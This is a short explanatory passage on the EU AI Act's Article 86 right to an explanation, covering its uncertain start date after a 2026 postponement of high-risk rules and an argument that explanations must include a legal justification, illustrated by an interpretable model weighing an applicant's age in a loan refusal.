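It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, until December 2, 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, but that article depends on the classification. High-risk systems already in use by December 2, 2027 will generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

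*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* also argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification for the decision, which is more than courts have clearly required. No model can supply that justification by itself. A GA2M can show exactly how much being 55 counted towards a refusal, but the lender still has to explain why it was entitled to consider age.
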